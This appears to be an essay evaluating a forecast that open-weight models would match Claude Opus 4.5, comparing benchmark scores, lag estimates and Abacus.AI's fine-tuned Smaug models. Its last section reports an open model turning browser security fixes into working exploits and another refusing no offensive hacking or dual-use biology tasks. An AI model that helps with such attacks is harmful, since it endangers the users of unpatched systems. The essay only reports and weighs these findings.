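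She did not say how to measure a match. A reasonable criterion is that an open-weight model scores at least as high as Opus 4.5 on the same version of a broad test. As with LiveBench, scores from different versions can't be compared. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Version 4.1 is harder, so its successor GLM-5.1 scored only 40 on it, going by the comparison in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

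### Which open model matched Opus 4.5 first

Three broad tests can settle the forecast. The first, the Artificial Analysis index, combines ten evaluations. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* gives Opus 4.5's score on it, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) announced a new open-weight leader. The second, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. The third is LiveBench, for which Abacus.AI gave recent scores in *Introducing the Smaug Line*.

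| Test | Opus 4.5 | First open-weight match found | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.0 | 49.7 | GLM-5 (50) | 11 February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's index | 149.89 | GLM-5.1 (149.94), then Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 7 and 20 April 2026 |
| LiveBench, June 2026 questions | Not listed (Opus 4.6 has 74.5) | Kimi K3 (79.2) | July 2026 |

GLM-5's match on Artificial Analysis came about two weeks after the forecast, but it was effectively a tie, since its score of 50 is rounded. The first match on Epoch AI's index is just as narrow. GLM-5.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 0.05 points, while the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI's table also has no entry for whether GLM-5.1's weights were public. Kimi K2.6, which the table lists as open-weight, is a safer choice for the first match, and it still came more than three months early.

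Judging the forecast by LiveBench takes more inference. Aigazine reported that Opus 4.5 led with 76.20 on an earlier set of questions, so its score can't be compared with Kimi K3's 79.2 on the June set. Opus 4.6 has to stand in for Opus 4.5, and Kimi K3 beats it by 4.7 points. Moonshot shipped Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Tunguz. If it released the weights a week or two later, as it did with its next model, an open model matched Opus 4.5 at about the forecast's due date. Another open model may have done so sooner, since Abacus.AI's comparison leaves out most of the spring releases.

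So Reddy was right as measured by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's index, and very probably as measured by LiveBench. The choice of test affects how early the match came much more than it affects whether she was right.

The forecast was cautious, however. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so a lag of that length would have put a match in late February. Reddy allowed until the end of July, about eight months after the release. Kimi K2.5 was also already close when she spoke. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and 148.22 on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error.

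Her own experience suggests that these scores don't fully measure how useful a model is. In February 2026, KDnuggets quoted her as saying she had "flirted with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen for a day" and gone back to Opus 4.5. A gap of less than three points on an index was evidently large enough for her to notice at work. If "performance" means how useful a model is to someone like Reddy, none of the three tests shows whether the forecast was right.

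### Whether the gap is closing

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, slightly more than Opus 4.5 did in November. The lag at that level was therefore about eight months, counted from GPT-5, although Opus 4.5 had been out for less than five when Kimi K2.6 passed it.

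Reddy also told White that the gap "is closing every month", but the evidence for that is weaker. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. In index points, the gap grew from about seven to eight. If the lag stays at four months, open models will match each closed model four months later but never catch up with the best ones.

Two other measurements are more favorable to her forecasts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

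The other comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which fitted trends to METR's time horizons. Open models were 4.4 months behind, but their horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which suggests that the leading models have since begun improving faster. That would remove the open models' advantage in growth rate.

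The gap also grows between open releases and shrinks when a new one ships, so someone who looks just after a big open release will see it closing. Mozilla put the gap on Epoch AI's index at five points on 1 September 2026, compared with the average of eight.

No dated forecast by Reddy from 2023 to 2025 about open models matching GPT-4 has turned up. Such a forecast would help show whether she usually expects progress too early or too late, and it could be checked against a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm scored models relative to the best result of their era and found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, in December 2024 (94.1 against 95.5), seven months after GPT-4o came out.

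### Why one estimate says three months and another six or seven

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

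The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The other 29 days passed before Raschka did his calculation, since the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures support Reddy's complaint that American labs are leaving open models to China.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag twice as long for cybersecurity, at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, when the best open model on its cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Part of the difference is timing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not out yet. Most of it probably comes from what the two indexes measure, because an overall index lets a model make up for weakness in one field with strength in another. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months outside cybersecurity, in a test of reasoning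 about photos of furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A company's own work resembles a private test, so a company choosing a model should probably expect a lag of more than three months.

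### Abacus.AI's own open models

The Smaug models that Abacus.AI announced in September 2026 show what a small company can do with open weights. Abacus.AI made each one by fine-tuning a Chinese model, or training its published weights further, on examples of agents at work.

| Model | Base | LiveBench overall, base → Smaug | LiveBench agentic coding, base → Smaug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2 → 77.4 | 46.8 → 61.1 |
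| Smaug Mini | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B | 75.3 → 76.9 | 61.4 → 60.8 |
| Smaug Agentic | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 79.2 → 79.5 | 62.2 → 64.6 |

Smaug Flash gained a lot in agentic coding. Smaug Agentic, the strongest of the three, is barely better overall than the free Moonshot model it is built on, so Moonshot deserves nearly all the credit for its performance. The gains look larger on some tests closer to office work. On JobBench, for example, Smaug Mini scored 50.5 and its base model scored 33.4, although Abacus.AI ran that comparison itself.

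Reddy warned White that developers worldwide could end up building on Chinese models. Her own company was doing so by September, presumably because those were the best models available to build on.

### Opus 4.6 and the "AI bubble"

On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Reddy posted that the model would top all leaderboards. She had already tested an early version, so her post was partly a report of what she had seen.

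Opus 4.6 did take first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which added that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had yet to be scored. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, scores 155.89 to Opus 4.6's 155.28. The difference is too small to show which model is better, but it puts Opus 4.6 second, so Reddy's forecast about "all leaderboards" was literally wrong. It was right if she meant only that Opus 4.6 would be among the very best models, which she was in a good position to know.

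Four days later she posted about a "Peak AI bubble moment". This seems to be the closest she has come to predicting a slowdown, but it concerns the market rather than what models can do. It doesn't contradict her forecasts of rapid progress, because investors can overpay for companies whose products keep improving, as they did with internet companies in the late 1990s. The post is hard to score because "peak" could refer to share prices, start-up valuations or the general mood.

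### Whether open models have proved safe

Reddy also uses the progress of open models to argue that warnings about them were wrong. In the KDnuggets article, she says that "they" refused to release GPT-3 openly because it was "too dangerous", that models ten times as powerful are now available to anyone, and that there has been "literally no danger whatsoever".

She mixes up GPT-2 and GPT-3 in her history. OpenAI famously held back GPT-2 in February 2019, citing concerns about malicious uses. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did keep GPT-3 closed in 2020, but it gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the model was too expensive for most people to run, and controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

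The GPT-2 episode supports her argument better. People who expected serious harm from that model were wrong, so it is fair to trust their next warning a little less.

But the absence of disaster so far is weak evidence about stronger models. Suppose one person thinks open models will never be dangerous, and another thinks they will become dangerous once they can reliably break into well-defended computers. Both would have expected GPT-3 and its early successors to do no great harm, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show which of them is right.

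Open models have since moved closer to the second person's threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The experiment harmed nobody, but such attacks are dangerous in the ordinary sense. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even Z.ai, which makes both models, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

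The best reply on Reddy's side is that defenders can use the same models. A hospital or a small software company can run one on its own machines to look for flaws without showing its code to anyone. The Firefox attacks depended on a delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and browser makers can shorten that delay. Attackers who want the strongest tools also have reason to prefer closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

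The best counterargument is that the maker of a closed model can cut off a user who misuses it, while nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The lag also matters, because if closed models gain a dangerous ability six months before open ones do, defenders have six months to use it to repair their systems. They will have less time if open models catch up faster, as Reddy hopes they will. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models are now too close behind for limits on closed ones to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.
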